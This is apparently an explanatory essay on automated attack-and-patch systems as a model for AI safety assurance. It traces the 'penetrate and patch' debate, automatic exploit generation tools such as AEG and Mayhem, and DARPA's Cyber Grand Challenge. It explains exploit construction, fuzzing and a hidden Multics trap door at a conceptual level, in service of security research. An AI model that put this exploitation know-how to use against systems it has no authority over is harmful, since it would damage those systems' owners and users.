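# Limits of autonomous attack-and-patch systems as a model for AI safety assurance

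## Attack-and-patch loops and the idea of assurance

An attack-and-patch loop repeatedly searches a system for failures, demonstrates them and repairs them, with little or no human help. People have done this by hand since the first computers that several users could share, and researchers began automating it in 2008. Programs that find, prove and patch software flaws without human intervention are called cyber reasoning systems. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held two contests for them, with finals in 2016 and 2025.

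Developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user by running programs, reading mail or browsing the web, face a similar problem. They want to find bad behaviour before an adversary or an accident reveals it, and they can automate both the search and the repair. How much confidence such a loop could justify depends first on what it establishes about ordinary software, which specialists have debated since the early 1970s.

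### Flaws, proofs and patches

Suppose a library runs a program that stores the names of its ten reading rooms in a numbered list. A visitor types a number, and the program prints the name at that position. The programmer forgot to check that the number is between 1 and 10. If a visitor types 12, the program reads two places past the end of the list and prints whatever is in memory there.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner does not want. Typing 5,000 might make the program try to read memory it isn't allowed to access, and the operating system would then stop it. That number is a proof of vulnerability, an input that demonstrates a flaw, often by causing a crash. If the memory just past the list holds the librarian's password, typing 12 prints it. This makes 12 an exploit, an input or program that uses a vulnerability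 to gain something such as control or secret data. Many crashes never lead to anything an attacker wants, and finding out whether one does can take far more work than causing it.

A patch is a change that removes the flaw, here a line that rejects any number outside the range 1 to 10. An oracle is the automatic check that decides whether a run counts as a failure. The simplest oracle checks for crashes. It would catch 5,000 but miss 12, because the program keeps running after 12. A better oracle flags any read outside the list, which catches both. An automated loop finds only the failures its oracle can detect. Neither of these oracles would detect the program printing "Map Room" for the Music Room, because that mistake breaks no rule about memory.

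Fuzzing, the simplest way to search, means running a program on a very large number of generated inputs to see which make it misbehave. A fuzzer for the library program might start from a valid number such as 7, alter it at random and run the program on each variant, thousands of times a second. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches, then keep and further alter the inputs that reach somewhere new, so the search gradually reaches deeper parts of the program. Fuzzing requires little understanding of the program, and every failure comes with the input that caused it. However, it is bad at reaching code that runs only for a rare value. If the library program had a staff menu behind one particular twelve-digit code, a fuzzer making ten thousand guesses a second would need about three years to try every code.

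Symbolic execution treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that drive a program down a chosen path. The analysis carries a symbol, say *n*, through the program in place of an actual number. At each branch it records the condition on *n* that sends execution one way or the other. It then passes the collected conditions to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints. For the unpatched library program, the solver immediately finds an *n* below 1 or above 10 that reaches the line that reads the list. Symbolic execution can also recover the staff code from the comparison that guards the menu. The number of paths limits this method. Thirty independent yes-or-no branches in a row make 2³⁰ paths, a little over a billion, and real programs have many thousands of branches. Builders of automated systems have therefore often combined the two methods, using fuzzing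 for most of the search and symbolic execution for branches that few inputs can pass.

### The loop, step by step

A search succeeds only if it reaches the faulty code under the conditions that trigger the fault and the oracle detects the failure. The system then has to demonstrate the flaw with an input that triggers it reliably. This screens out false alarms, which waste effort and can lead to changes to correct code. The demonstration also has to work on the program as people run it, since a crash that depends on a quirk of the test environment may pose no threat.

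Repair is difficult because a patch has to remove the cause of a vulnerability, and the proof of vulnerability shows only one of its effects. Suppose a program can safely handle only the numbers 1 to 10, and the known exploit enters 12. A patch that refuses 12 stops that exploit but still lets an attacker use 11 or 13. A patch that refuses everything above 10 may still let zero and negative numbers through.

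The system then checks the repair by running the old proof again to see whether the failure is gone, and running the program's ordinary tests to see whether its useful functions still work. A patch that refused every number would pass the first check but leave the library without a room guide. A repair that passes every automatic check is a plausible patch, but it may still be wrong in ways the checks don't cover.

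Deployment must patch every running copy without breaking anything that relies on the old behaviour. It must also be fast, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is in copies that still lack it. Finally, the system searches again, and this round must cover the patch itself, which is new code and can contain new flaws. The procedure has no rule for when to stop. If a round finds nothing, there may be no flaws left, or there may be flaws that the search cannot reach or the oracle cannot detect.

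### What a loop could be evidence for

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a stated safety claim about a system is true. People who run attack-and-patch loops tend to conflate three such claims, which need very different evidence.

"We found and fixed these flaws" is a claim about past repairs. The loop supports it directly by showing that the inputs that used to break the program no longer do. If the patches are correct, the claim is true even if the program has other flaws.

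"Flaws are now rare" is a claim of rarity, and it reaches beyond what anyone has seen. The natural evidence is a long search that finds less and less. That evidence counts only so far as the search resembles what users and attackers will do later, and a falling rate of discovery can also mean that a fuzzer has used up the places it is able to reach. (How much a clean test can show is partly a matter of statistics.)

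"There are no flaws of this kind" is a claim of absence. It covers every possible input, including those nobody tried, so supporting it requires an argument about how the program is built. For the library program, the argument is short. If every read of the list passes through one small function, and that function rejects numbers outside 1 to 10, then no visitor can read past the end. The claim is still limited. It doesn't cover misnamed rooms, and it holds only if the hardware executes the check as written.

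In *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, a history of military computer security, MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) distinguish inductive knowledge, which comes from tests, from deductive knowledge, which comes from proof. They note that computer systems are usually too complex to test exhaustively in practice, which drove much of the effort to obtain deductive knowledge.

### "Penetrate and patch"

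The dispute began with time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. The US Air Force wanted to put secret and unclassified work on the same machines, but could not do so safely because a user with a low clearance might write a program that bypassed the controls. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report by a panel of specialists, estimated that the resulting duplication and inefficiency cost about $100 million a year.

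To test whether a machine was safe enough, a "tiger team" would act as a legitimate user with limited access and try to get at everything else. Anderson wrote that none of the known tiger team efforts had failed so far, and the panel called patching known faults without a better technical foundation futile as a way to make a machine safe enough. After one successful break-in, the user and the manufacturer of a large system made more than 250 changes to its operating system, which took 10 to 15 person-years including testing. A second attack on the repaired system succeeded in less than one person-week.

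The panel also estimated costs. Breaking into an unrepaired system would cost less than $3,000 and breaking into a repaired one about $8,000, while the repairs themselves would cost about $500,000. These are rough figures from people arguing for a research budget, and the entry for a system redesigned from scratch, which reads "blocked", was a hope. However, the repaired system was broken into much faster than the three months the panel allowed for finding a remaining hole.

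The best-documented attack of the period was on Multics, a time-sharing system that grew out of work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that Honeywell sold. Its designers had made security a goal from the start. Two Air Force officers carried out the attack and published their results in 1974. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints those results with a commentary. Working part-time, the officers set out to find one vulnerability in each of three areas, the hardware, the software and the operating procedures, and they found three in the software alone. The attack took about 257 person-hours and $1,560 of computing.

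The critics cared more about what happened after the repairs. Honeywell released a new Multics machine that corrected the implementation flaws the team had reported, and the team broke into that one too, at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, traces the new flaw to the changes meant to correct the old ones. The demonstration took place in September 1973, and Karger and Schell record that Honeywell did not identify the cause until the following March. Meanwhile, the developers at MIT kept a list of verified holes that still needed fixing. The list was in its sixth revision by February 1974, as the title of Saltzer (1974), *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, indicates.

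Schell's article contains the fullest version of the case against what he called the "penetrate and patch treadmill". Part of the case is logical, since a team's failure to find a hole does not prove that none exists. Trying every possible program would settle the matter, but for any substantial computer this would take longer than the sun will last. The designer must also find and close every hole, because an attacker needs only one.

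The rest of Schell's argument comes from experience. New attackers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could. Holes arose mostly from oversights in difficult designs, and the people repairing them faced the same difficulty, so they were likely to make new mistakes. Even junior professionals succeeded when assigned to attack a system. This evidence is weaker than the logical part of the argument. Schell considered only evaluations he had taken part in, and several of his examples concern versions of one operating system, GCOS, whose designers had not planned for hostile users. A better-built system might not keep yielding holes at the same rate.

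Deliberate flaws were a further problem. The Multics team planted a trap door, a hidden way around the security checks, in the manufacturer's master copy of the system. It took fewer than ten instructions out of 100,000 and responded only to a password. Schell reports that the manufacturer could not find it, even after learning that it existed and how it worked, and distributed it to customers. Testers who do not know the trigger have almost no chance of finding such a trap door by accident. In 2002, Karger and Schell still considered this the decisive weakness of testing by attack.

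Schell wrote that the Air Force was lucky its computers were so easy to break into. He thought the danger would be greater once tiger teams began to fail and people took their failure as proof of security.

### Evaluation by design, and the reply

The critics wanted to replace the search for holes with an argument that there were none. Anderson set out the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must resist tampering, run on every attempt, and be small enough for analysts to examine completely. It does for an operating system what the one small function does for the library program. GCOS had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to examine completely. A prototype "security kernel", the core of software and hardware that does the checking,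 was running in 1974 with about 1,000 instructions.

Mathematics covered the design of the kernel, but Schell acknowledged that confidence in the working program rested more on careful engineering and extensive tests. He also mentioned "in passing" that a tiger team had tried and failed to break the prototype, though by his own argument this should count as almost no evidence of security.

The Air Force ordered an end to the kernel programme in 1976, but the idea survived in a scheme for grading commercial products. The Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* describes it as a distillation of what many researchers considered the soundest principles for protecting information on shared machines. The Orange Book's seven classes ran from D, for minimal protection,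 to A1, which required a formally verified design. Evaluators were to judge a product by its features, structure and documentation, so that a grade would mean more than that the product had withstood the latest attack.

The results disappointed even people who had helped to start the effort. Lipner, a member of Anderson's panel, counts 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998 in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), including repeat evaluations of some products. Sixty fell in two of the lower classes, C2 and B1, and only four reached A1. Few customers wanted the more secure systems. When independent researchers began publishing holes in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products fared no better than the rest, and in 2014 the American successor to the scheme gave up broad evaluation of operating systems as not worth its cost. This record is strong evidence against paperwork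 as a substitute for attack, but much weaker evidence about verified design, which few commercial products used.

From the beginning, defenders of penetration testing made the modest claim that it finds real flaws at low cost. In *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues described breaking into a major time-sharing system and called penetration testing a cost-effective tool for use until new designs such as the security kernel became available. The critics' own accounts support this, since 257 hours of work on Multics was little for what it uncovered. Karger and Schell grant that attacks can identify some classes of vulnerability for repair, and Karger was by then working in a laboratory that used them for this purpose. Penetration testing also remained part of certification. Weissman wrote *Security Penetration Testing Guideline* as a chapter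 of a handbook for certifying trusted systems.

Schell later held that the techniques of the 1980s, the alternative to attack-and-patch, had produced "bug-free software". A practitioner who had worked with the Orange Book replied in Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* that such software was merely too hard to patch, and that its owners protected it by adjusting everything around it. Being so hard to change becomes a serious problem when a system's assumptions turn out to be wrong.

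The two sides agreed on more than their heated argument suggests. The critics accepted that attacking and patching a system can show that particular flaws were repaired. But they denied that it could show that no flaws remained, and they doubted that it made flaws rare, because people were slow, teams differed in skill, and repairs introduced new mistakes.

A machine might remove those last obstacles. The Multics team had already tried this on a small scale. For 1,100 operating hours, spread over a year, a program called the "subverter" ran in the background on MIT's machine and tried one forbidden operation a minute. It never caught a component failing. Experiments with it did expose a design error that let the hardware skip its own permission check, and Honeywell indicated informally that a later modification to the machine had introduced the error. A program that tests every change immediately,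 millions of times, should catch more mistakes of that sort than a team that visits every few months. But its oracle still has blind spots, and it still cannot try every input or guess a hidden password. The record since 2008 can begin to show whether automating the loop removes the old objection or only speeds up the loop.

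## Automatic exploit generation, 2008 to 2014

The subverter on the Multics machine could try forbidden operations all year, but turning a flaw into a break-in still took an expert. Between 2008 and 2014 a few researchers, most of them around David Brumley at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote programs that did parts of that work. They presented the programs mainly as a help to defenders, who had far more known bugs than they could fix. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, had more than 103,000 open bugs in January 2013, according to *Automatic Exploit Generation*, the Carnegie Mellon group's overview of its research. A working exploit proves that a bug is dangerous, so maintainers can fix that bug first.

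### Exploits as solutions to a formula

In the library program, the conditions that symbolic execution collects amount to a bug condition, which is that the visitor's number is below 1 or above 10. Countless numbers meet this condition, but most are useless to an attacker. An attacker who wants the librarian's password adds an exploit condition, which is that the program must read the position holding the password. Only 12 meets both conditions, and a solver can find it without trying the other numbers.

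Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, wrote the idea as one equation:

Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true

Here ε is an input. Π_bug is true if ε drives the program into an unsafe state, and Π_exploit is true if that state achieves the attacker's goal. An input that makes both true is an exploit. If the solver finds none, the system drops that bug and continues searching.

Most of these systems were designed to obtain more than a password, usually a shell, which is a command prompt with all the privileges of the program under attack. A running program stores the address of the instruction to execute next in the same memory as its ordinary data. If a flaw lets input overwrite that address, an attacker may be able to choose which instructions the program runs, such as ones that open a shell.

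Whether a bug can be exploited depends on details that the source code doesn't show. Avgerinos and colleagues give the example of a program that copies 12 bytes into a space declared to hold 10. Compilers tend to round such spaces up to 16 bytes, so the extra two bytes overwrite nothing that matters. The program therefore meets the bug condition but not the exploit condition.

A system that has found a candidate exploit can run it and see whether a shell appears. This test is a much better oracle than a crash detector because it almost never flags a bug that doesn't matter.

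The method uses tools from program verification, which tries to prove programs safe, but an attacker needs only one exploitable path. AEG could therefore skip most of the search. For example, it considered only inputs long enough to overflow the program's largest buffers. AEG was built on KLEE, a general symbolic execution tool that on its own found only one of the bugs AEG exploited. Someone certifying a program can't narrow the search this way, because the skipped part may contain a flaw.

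### From patches and crashes to whole programs

The earliest of these systems started from a patch. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) asked whether a machine, given the old and new versions of a program, could construct an attack on the old one. Many patches add a missing input check, and an input that fails the new check will probably do harm in the old version. Comparing the two versions can therefore show an attacker which inputs to try.

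The team tested five Microsoft programs with patches from Windows Update and produced an exploit for each, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. The team knew of no public exploit for three of the flaws. The method worked only on flaws that a patch had fixed by adding a check, so it would have failed if Microsoft had enlarged the buffer instead.

The team defined an "exploit" as any input that violates a stated safety policy. One of the five exploits exposed protected files on a web server, another froze the whole machine, and the other three at first only crashed the program. The team gained control in those three cases by repeating the attack until the memory happened to have the layout it required. The team also had to confirm the file leak and the freeze by hand, because it had no automatic check for either.

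Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called the paper overstated, since a fully working exploit takes many steps and the system automated only one. The criticism was largely fair, and in 2012 Brumley and three colleagues wrote that the system had not automatically generated exploits that take control of a program. But the warning about patches did not depend on full automation. According to measurements that the 2008 paper cites, about 24 hours passed before 80 percent of the machines using Windows Update had even checked for a new patch. An attacker who needed minutes to locate a flaw and trigger it had most of a day to finish the job by hand. (Recent tools that derive attacks from patches have made this problem more pressing.)

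For a master's thesis at Oxford, Sean Heelan studied whether a machine could take an input that crashes a program and decide whether the bug is exploitable by building the exploit. Heelan (2009), in *Game Over! Thank you for playing Academia*, describes a system of about 7,000 lines that did this for three kinds of buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data. Heelan demonstrated it on several benchmarks, including a vulnerability in a large server application. Someone still had to supply the crash, and the analysis was slow. In *Automatic exploit generation* (2009), Heelan reports that an unoptimised version increased the running time of `ls`, a small program that lists files, from milliseconds to about 20 seconds. Each new class of flaw also required more human work, and Heelan suspected that assisting experts might be better than replacing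 them.

AEG, which Avgerinos and colleagues published in 2011, combined the whole sequence in one system. Given a program's source code, it searched for a bug, built an exploit and ran it to confirm that a shell appeared. It produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, two of them for zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to the programs' maintainers. The average time was 114.6 seconds, but nine of the exploits took less than 20 seconds each and one, for a mail program, took 21 minutes.

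The system generated ten of the exploits without any information from its users about what to try. For the other six, the team supplied part of the input, such as the "@" of an email address, and in one case nearly all of it. Both zero-days required the attacker to control settings on the machine where the program was running, and Avgerinos and colleagues concede that such attacks are "not terribly exciting".

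Mayhem did the same work without source code, which users and attackers often don't have. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) reports exploits for 29 programs, 22 on Linux and seven on Windows. Two of the exploits used previously undocumented vulnerabilities. Each exploit took between about two seconds and nearly four hours to generate. In ten cases the team started Mayhem from an input already known to crash the program. When they shortened these inputs for six programs, removing a single character was often enough to keep Mayhem from finding the bug within the time limit.

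Both teams picked programs with published vulnerabilities, so 16 exploits for 14 programs and 29 for 29 are not success rates. A smaller exercise in *Automatic Exploit Generation* comes closer to measuring a success rate. In June 2012 the group ran a crude fuzzer for 13 minutes on the 1,168 programs in one directory of Debian, another version of Linux. It caused 756 crashes, which the group traced to 52 distinct bugs. The researchers checked the bugs by hand and found that five could be exploited to take control of the program. Mayhem produced exploits for four of those five, each in under half a minute, and failed on the fifth because a single redundant condition overwhelmed the solver.

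### Why the method stayed narrow

The most basic obstacle was the number of paths, which can double at every branch and again on every pass through a loop that contains one. *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a seven-line program that reads 100 characters, counts the Bs, and fails if the count is exactly 75. Two inputs are enough to run every line, one with 75 Bs and one with none. But the program has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, and a path chosen at random has about one chance in four million of reaching the failure. Four leading tools, including Mayhem, did not find the failure within an hour.

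The 2014 paper's remedy, veritesting, merges many paths into a single formula, and it found the failure in 47 seconds. However, the merged formulas are harder to solve. Among 1,023 Debian programs, veritesting reached more of the code in 446 and less in 206. Brumley and colleagues ran into the same trade-off in 2008. For one Windows network service, their solver handled a formula covering 496 paths in about 20 seconds but ran out of memory on one covering 10,416.

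The systems also handled only a few kinds of flaw. AEG and Mayhem modelled two, overflows and a mistake in the way programs format text. Neither could exploit flaws in the heap, the region of memory that a program allocates and frees as it runs. Better testing tools would not solve this by themselves, Heelan explained in 2009, because an attacker usually has to arrange the memory before exploiting a heap flaw, and the run that triggers the crash contains no information about how to do that. Years later, Heelan's doctoral thesis, *Greybox automatic exploit generation for heap overflows in language interpreters*, still called automatic exploitation of one class of heap flaw "a largely open problem".

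Finally, the researchers usually left out the protections that ordinary computers already had. One protection stops the computer from running data as instructions, and another shuffles the locations of things in memory so that an attacker cannot predict them. AEG did not try to defeat either, and Cha and colleagues write that these defences would probably stop the exploits Mayhem generated. Separate work by the group showed that a machine could often adapt a blocked exploit when enough of the program stayed unshuffled, but the Mayhem experiments did not include that step. In *PhD Thesis*, Heelan later judged that the 2009 approach works in some settings with limited protections, such as cheap internet-connected devices, but that it was not a reasonable path to real-world exploit generation.

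### Every program in Debian

The group then ran an extended Mayhem on every program it could extract from Debian, which removed the problem of hand-picked examples. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, gives later totals of 37,391 programs at about five minutes each, with a cost of 28 cents per new bug and $21 per exploit that opened a shell.

| | Total | For each exploit |
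|---|---|---|
| Programs | 37,391 | 150 |
| Crashes | 2.6 million | 10,400 |
| New bugs | 13,875 | 56 |
| Exploits giving a shell | 250 | 1 |

Each bug caused about 190 crashes on average, and Mayhem found exploits for fewer than 2 percent of the bugs. The true share of exploitable bugs could be higher, because Mayhem can miss exploits that exist. In the hand-checked exercise, about a tenth of the bugs were exploitable, but that fuzzer gave every program a very long file name, which makes overflows more likely.

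The round figures are not quite consistent. Brumley also says the whole effort took three years of processor time, which is 42 minutes per program rather than five. At 28 cents a bug, 13,875 bugs cost $3,885, or about $15.50 per exploit rather than $21. The $21 figure matches the counts in the 2014 paper, which reports 11,687 bugs and 152 confirmed exploits in 33,248 programs. The 28 cents in that paper is an estimate of what the computing would have cost on rented Amazon machines, and it excludes the labour of building the system and reporting the bugs.

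Even with these corrections, the price is very low, but the exploits are less valuable than they seem. Brumley compares it with the $145,000 that a contestant known as Loki won for three exploits against current web browsers, more than $48,000 each. Those exploits worked against heavily defended and very widely used programs. Many of the Debian exploits attack small utilities, and an attacker gains nothing by opening a shell through a program if they could already run commands with the same privileges. While the study was under way, Rebert (2013) told a security mailing list in *Re: 1.2k bug reports for Debian, some may be security* that most of the bugs had no security implications.

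In the 2014 counts, the system found bugs in 4,379 programs and none in the other 28,869, or 87 percent. The result for those 28,869 shows only that they did not crash on the inputs this search generated, about 6,000 per program on average. The inputs were small, with three command-line arguments of at most 10, 2 and 2 characters and files of 24 bytes, though one extra round used longer files. The system did not test network connections. In nearly 10,000 of the programs, it never reached a branch that depended on the input, so it had nothing to explore.

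Coverage was low even where the search made progress. On the set of 1,023 programs, five minutes of analysis reached about 30 percent of the code, and half an hour reached about 40 percent. Some of the unreached code was library code that the programs could never run. The oracle detected only crashes, so it missed silent leaks.

For 46 of the 1,023 programs, the search followed every possible path to its end. If it found no crash in one of these programs, that amounts to a claim that no input of the permitted size would crash it, provided the system's model of the processor was right. The group reports in its overview that it took almost a year to stop finding mistakes in the model of a single family of instructions.

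Searching the other programs for longer may bring steeply diminishing returns. *Fuzzing*, by Böhme and Falk, reports later experiments in which finding each additional bug in the same time could require doubling the number of machines. Those experiments used fuzzing, not symbolic execution, so they are only suggestive for the Debian search. If the same pattern held there, ten minutes without a finding would be little better than five as evidence that a program is safe.

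### Attack without repair

By 2014 the Carnegie Mellon group believed that machines could find and exploit certain flaws in programs about the size of common Linux utilities. In its overview, the group called the problem "far from being solved" and said the techniques could not handle browsers or document readers. It also reported that some security researchers doubted the approach would ever be practical in many settings. The group was more optimistic, noting that eight years earlier such techniques could analyse only a single call to a program's interface. It advised defenders to assume that attackers might have similar tools.

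None of the four systems wrote a patch. Avgerinos and colleagues suggested using AEG's exploits to generate filters that recognise and block similar attacks, but a filter leaves the flaw in place. In the Debian study, people did all the repairs. The team found 11,687 bugs. By the time of the 2014 paper, it had reported 1,043 crashes, and Debian's maintainers had fixed 162 bugs. Every report included an input that reproduced the crash, and no maintainer marked a report as unreproducible. Even so, finding the right developer and disclosing possible vulnerabilities responsibly took up most of the team's time. Rebert thought the maintainers had to judge which crashes were dangerous, since that could require deep familiarity with the program.

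Mayhem had made flaws easier to find, and people could not keep up with the number it found. Brumley's team added automatic patching to Mayhem for DARPA's 2016 contest, which the system won.

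## The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2014 to 2016

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge was the first public contest in which machines ran the whole attack-and-patch loop against one another. *Behind CGC* (Makowski, 2019), a talk from the organisers' side, describes the aim as creating automatic defences that could reason about flaws, write patches and deploy them on a network in real time. *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson) reports 104 teams at the start in 2014, 28 in a qualifying round in June 2015 and seven in the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. The top three teams won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 (DARPA, 2016).

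The rules allowed no human help in the final. Each team's system ran on 64 servers on a stage, and its builders watched from nearby with no network connection to the machines. If a system hit a bug in its own code, nobody could fix it.

### Small programs on a simplified system

The contest's programs were much simpler than commercial software. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* counts 213 of them, 131 for the qualifying round and 82 for the final. Each was a small network service, a program that answers requests from other computers. Its author planted at least one vulnerability in it and had to supply an attack that proved the flaw was real. Some flaws imitated famous ones, such as the one the Slammer worm used to spread, but the programs were new to every team.

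The services ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA created for the contest. Programs on DECREE could not store files and could make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, such as receiving data or asking for memory, whereas Linux offers more than 300. Having so few requests spared the teams much work, since symbolic execution needs a model of what each one does. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), by the team whose system came third, compares the contest with DARPA's first race for driverless cars, which took place in a desert. It suggests that the 2016 systems would struggle with real-world software as much as those cars would have in a city.

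The final ran for 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the contest's data. Some accounts list 95 rounds, probably because the numbering starts at zero. Usually 15 services were in play at once, and each stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average.

All seven teams started with identical copies of each service. In any round a system could attack its rivals' copies, replace its own copy with a patched one, do both or neither. The organisers ran the attacks and installed the patches themselves. They also let every team download its rivals' patches and look for vulnerabilities in them.

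In the qualifying round, crashing the program was enough to prove a vulnerability. The final used a stricter test, in which an attack had to either crash the program with particular values in the processor, which stood in for taking control of it, or read four bytes of secret data. Like AEG's test for a shell, this excluded crashes that an attacker couldn't use.

### The price of a patch

For each service in each round, a team's score was:

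100 × availability × security × evaluation

*House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) explains how the organisers chose these factors. The organisers multiplied the factors together so that a team could not win by excelling at only one.

Availability ran from 0 to 1. The formula needed it because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. The organisers ran automatic tests to check whether each service still worked, and they compared its speed and memory use with the original's. The availability score was the worse of these two results. An overhead of up to 5 percent in time or memory did not lower the score.

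Security was 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation, the factor for attacking, started at 1 and rose by 1/6 for each rival, out of six, that the team exploited.

| One service in one round | No rival exploits it | A rival exploits it |
|---|---|---|
| Team sends no attacks | 200 | 100 |
| Team exploits all six rivals | 400 | 200 |
| Service is down after a replacement | 0 | (no attacks run) |

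Under the rule in the last row, a replaced service scored zero for one round, which imitated the cost of downtime in a real business and gave rivals time to study the patch. A team that replaced a service nobody was attacking therefore lost 200 points, and it saved 100 for each exploited round that the patch later prevented. A precautionary patch had to prevent two exploited rounds to break even, and a third to gain anything. The threshold was the same for a team that was exploiting all its rivals, because its attacks doubled both the loss and the saving.

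Suppose a service is in play for 17 rounds. Unpatched, it earns 3,400 points if no rival exploits it and 2,400 if one exploits it in each of the last ten rounds. With a perfect patch installed before any attack, it earns 3,200 in both cases, so patching loses 200 points if no attack comes and gains 800 if one does.

The decision to patch therefore depended on how many services rivals would exploit. If rivals exploit 70 percent of services, and each exploited service suffers ten bad rounds, an average patch saves 700 points and loses 200. At the actual share, 20 of 82, an average patch saves about 244 points, and almost any defect wipes out the 44-point gain. A patch that lowered availability by 5 percent would lose 10 points a round, or 160 over the remaining 16 rounds.

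Waiting for an attack before patching lost fewer points. A service under attack scored only 100 points a round, so taking it down for a round to patch it lost 100 points, and preventing one round of exploitation made up for that. But the systems could not easily tell when a rival had exploited them. They could see that a service had crashed, but a crash might mean only that a rival had found a bug it could not exploit.

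In an interview with Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, Rebert, who led the Mayhem team, explained how the system decided whether to patch a bug. If Mayhem found the bug within seconds, its builders assumed that rivals would find it too, so the system was more likely to patch it. Brumley adds that Mayhem might keep the flawed original if a patch slowed the program by more than 5 percent and nobody seemed to be attacking.

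### An entrant that did nothing

Mayhem won by about 8,000 points. The scores below come from *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), the longest account by any finalist. Davidson provides the ranks and the estimates of what each team gained or lost by defending its services.

| System | Final score | Security rank | Evaluation rank | Availability rank | Net effect of defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
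| Mayhem | 270,042 | 6 | 6 | 1 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 1 | 4 | 2 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 4 | 2 | 6 | −17,197 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 7 | 7 | 3 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 5 | 5 | 7 | −24,690 |

The winner ranked sixth of seven teams both at protecting its services and at attacking others. It ranked first only at keeping its services running, which was easier because it patched just ten of them. Five teams lost points by defending themselves.

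Soon after the contest, a security researcher used score files released by DARPA to calculate what an entrant would have scored by connecting and then doing nothing. The researcher gave this hypothetical entrant 200 points for each service in each round, or 100 if any system exploited any rival's copy of that service in that round. The total was 258,500 points, which would have taken third place and the $750,000 prize.

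The researcher gave two caveats. The calculation relies on the organisers' scoring, which the researcher could not fully audit. It also counts only attacks that succeeded against someone, so it would overstate an idle entrant's score if attacks that failed because every rival had patched might have worked on that entrant. This effect is probably minor, since such an attack would have had to fail against Mayhem, which left most of its services unpatched. Still, the idle entrant led Mechanical Phish by only 4,048 points, and about 41 more exploited rounds would have erased that lead.

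Team Shellphish made its own estimate, assuming that once an exploit for a service existed, rivals would use it in every later round. Under that assumption, an entrant that did nothing would have scored 255,678 and also placed third. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* argues that nobody should judge DARPA by this outcome, because it depended on the scores that teams happened to achieve. That is a fair point about the exact placing, but it does not explain why most teams would have done better without their defences.

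The 258,500 figure also shows that successful attacks were uncommon. If nobody had exploited anything, an idle entrant would have earned 284,400 points over the services' combined 1,422 rounds. The difference of 25,900 points means that attacks succeeded in 259 of those rounds, or 18 percent. Patching all 82 services as a precaution would have lost 16,400 points. Even if every patch had been flawless and in place before the first attack, the net gain would have been at most 9,500 points, or about 116 per service.

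Mayhem was nearly idle for much of the contest. Its builders noticed from the traffic records that it had stopped sending attacks, including the dummy ones it normally sent every round. Sources differ on how long this lasted. Computerworld reported that Mayhem was out of action for most of the final 30 rounds. Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* put the crash "more than halfway" through. Team Shellphish writes that Mayhem was offline for most of the second half and made its last successful attack in round 49.

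The round-by-round scores show that Mayhem did not outscore a hypothetical entrant that did nothing in any of the last 58 rounds, from round 38 to the end. It built its whole lead earlier, while it was exploiting rivals heavily, and kept it because the other systems lost points on patches they mostly did not need.

### Mechanical Phish and its 78 patches

Mechanical Phish is the clearest example of the drawbacks of those patches. Its builders, the Shellphish group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, considered patching only the services they could exploit, reasoning that rivals would have exploits for them too. A few hours before the start, they decided to patch everything.

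They reasoned from an estimate that rivals would exploit about 70 percent of services. Systems had crashed roughly that share of programs in the qualifying round, and Mechanical Phish could exploit the same share of DARPA's sample programs. In the final, the share of services exploited was 24 percent. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 services but produced exploits for only 15, still more than any rival. Part of the gap came from a stray line of code that stopped it from exploiting any service made up of several programs, and much of the rest came from scheduling faults that the team never fully identified. Had the finalists' software worked as designed, the estimate might have been much closer, and patching everything might have been the right choice.

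The system generated patches for 78 of the 82 services and later withdrew 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. That is 22 percent. In tests on the qualifying programs before the final, the figure had been below 2 percent, and this had persuaded the team to drop nearly all testing during the contest. A patched program only had to survive a few short, fixed inputs without crashing. (AI-written patches have since passed far more demanding tests and still been wrong.)

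Mechanical Phish lost about 17,000 points to downtime after patching. Bugs increased the loss. Two parts of the system registered the end of a round at different times, so it sometimes submitted several patches for one service and lost a round for each. It made 107 submissions in all.

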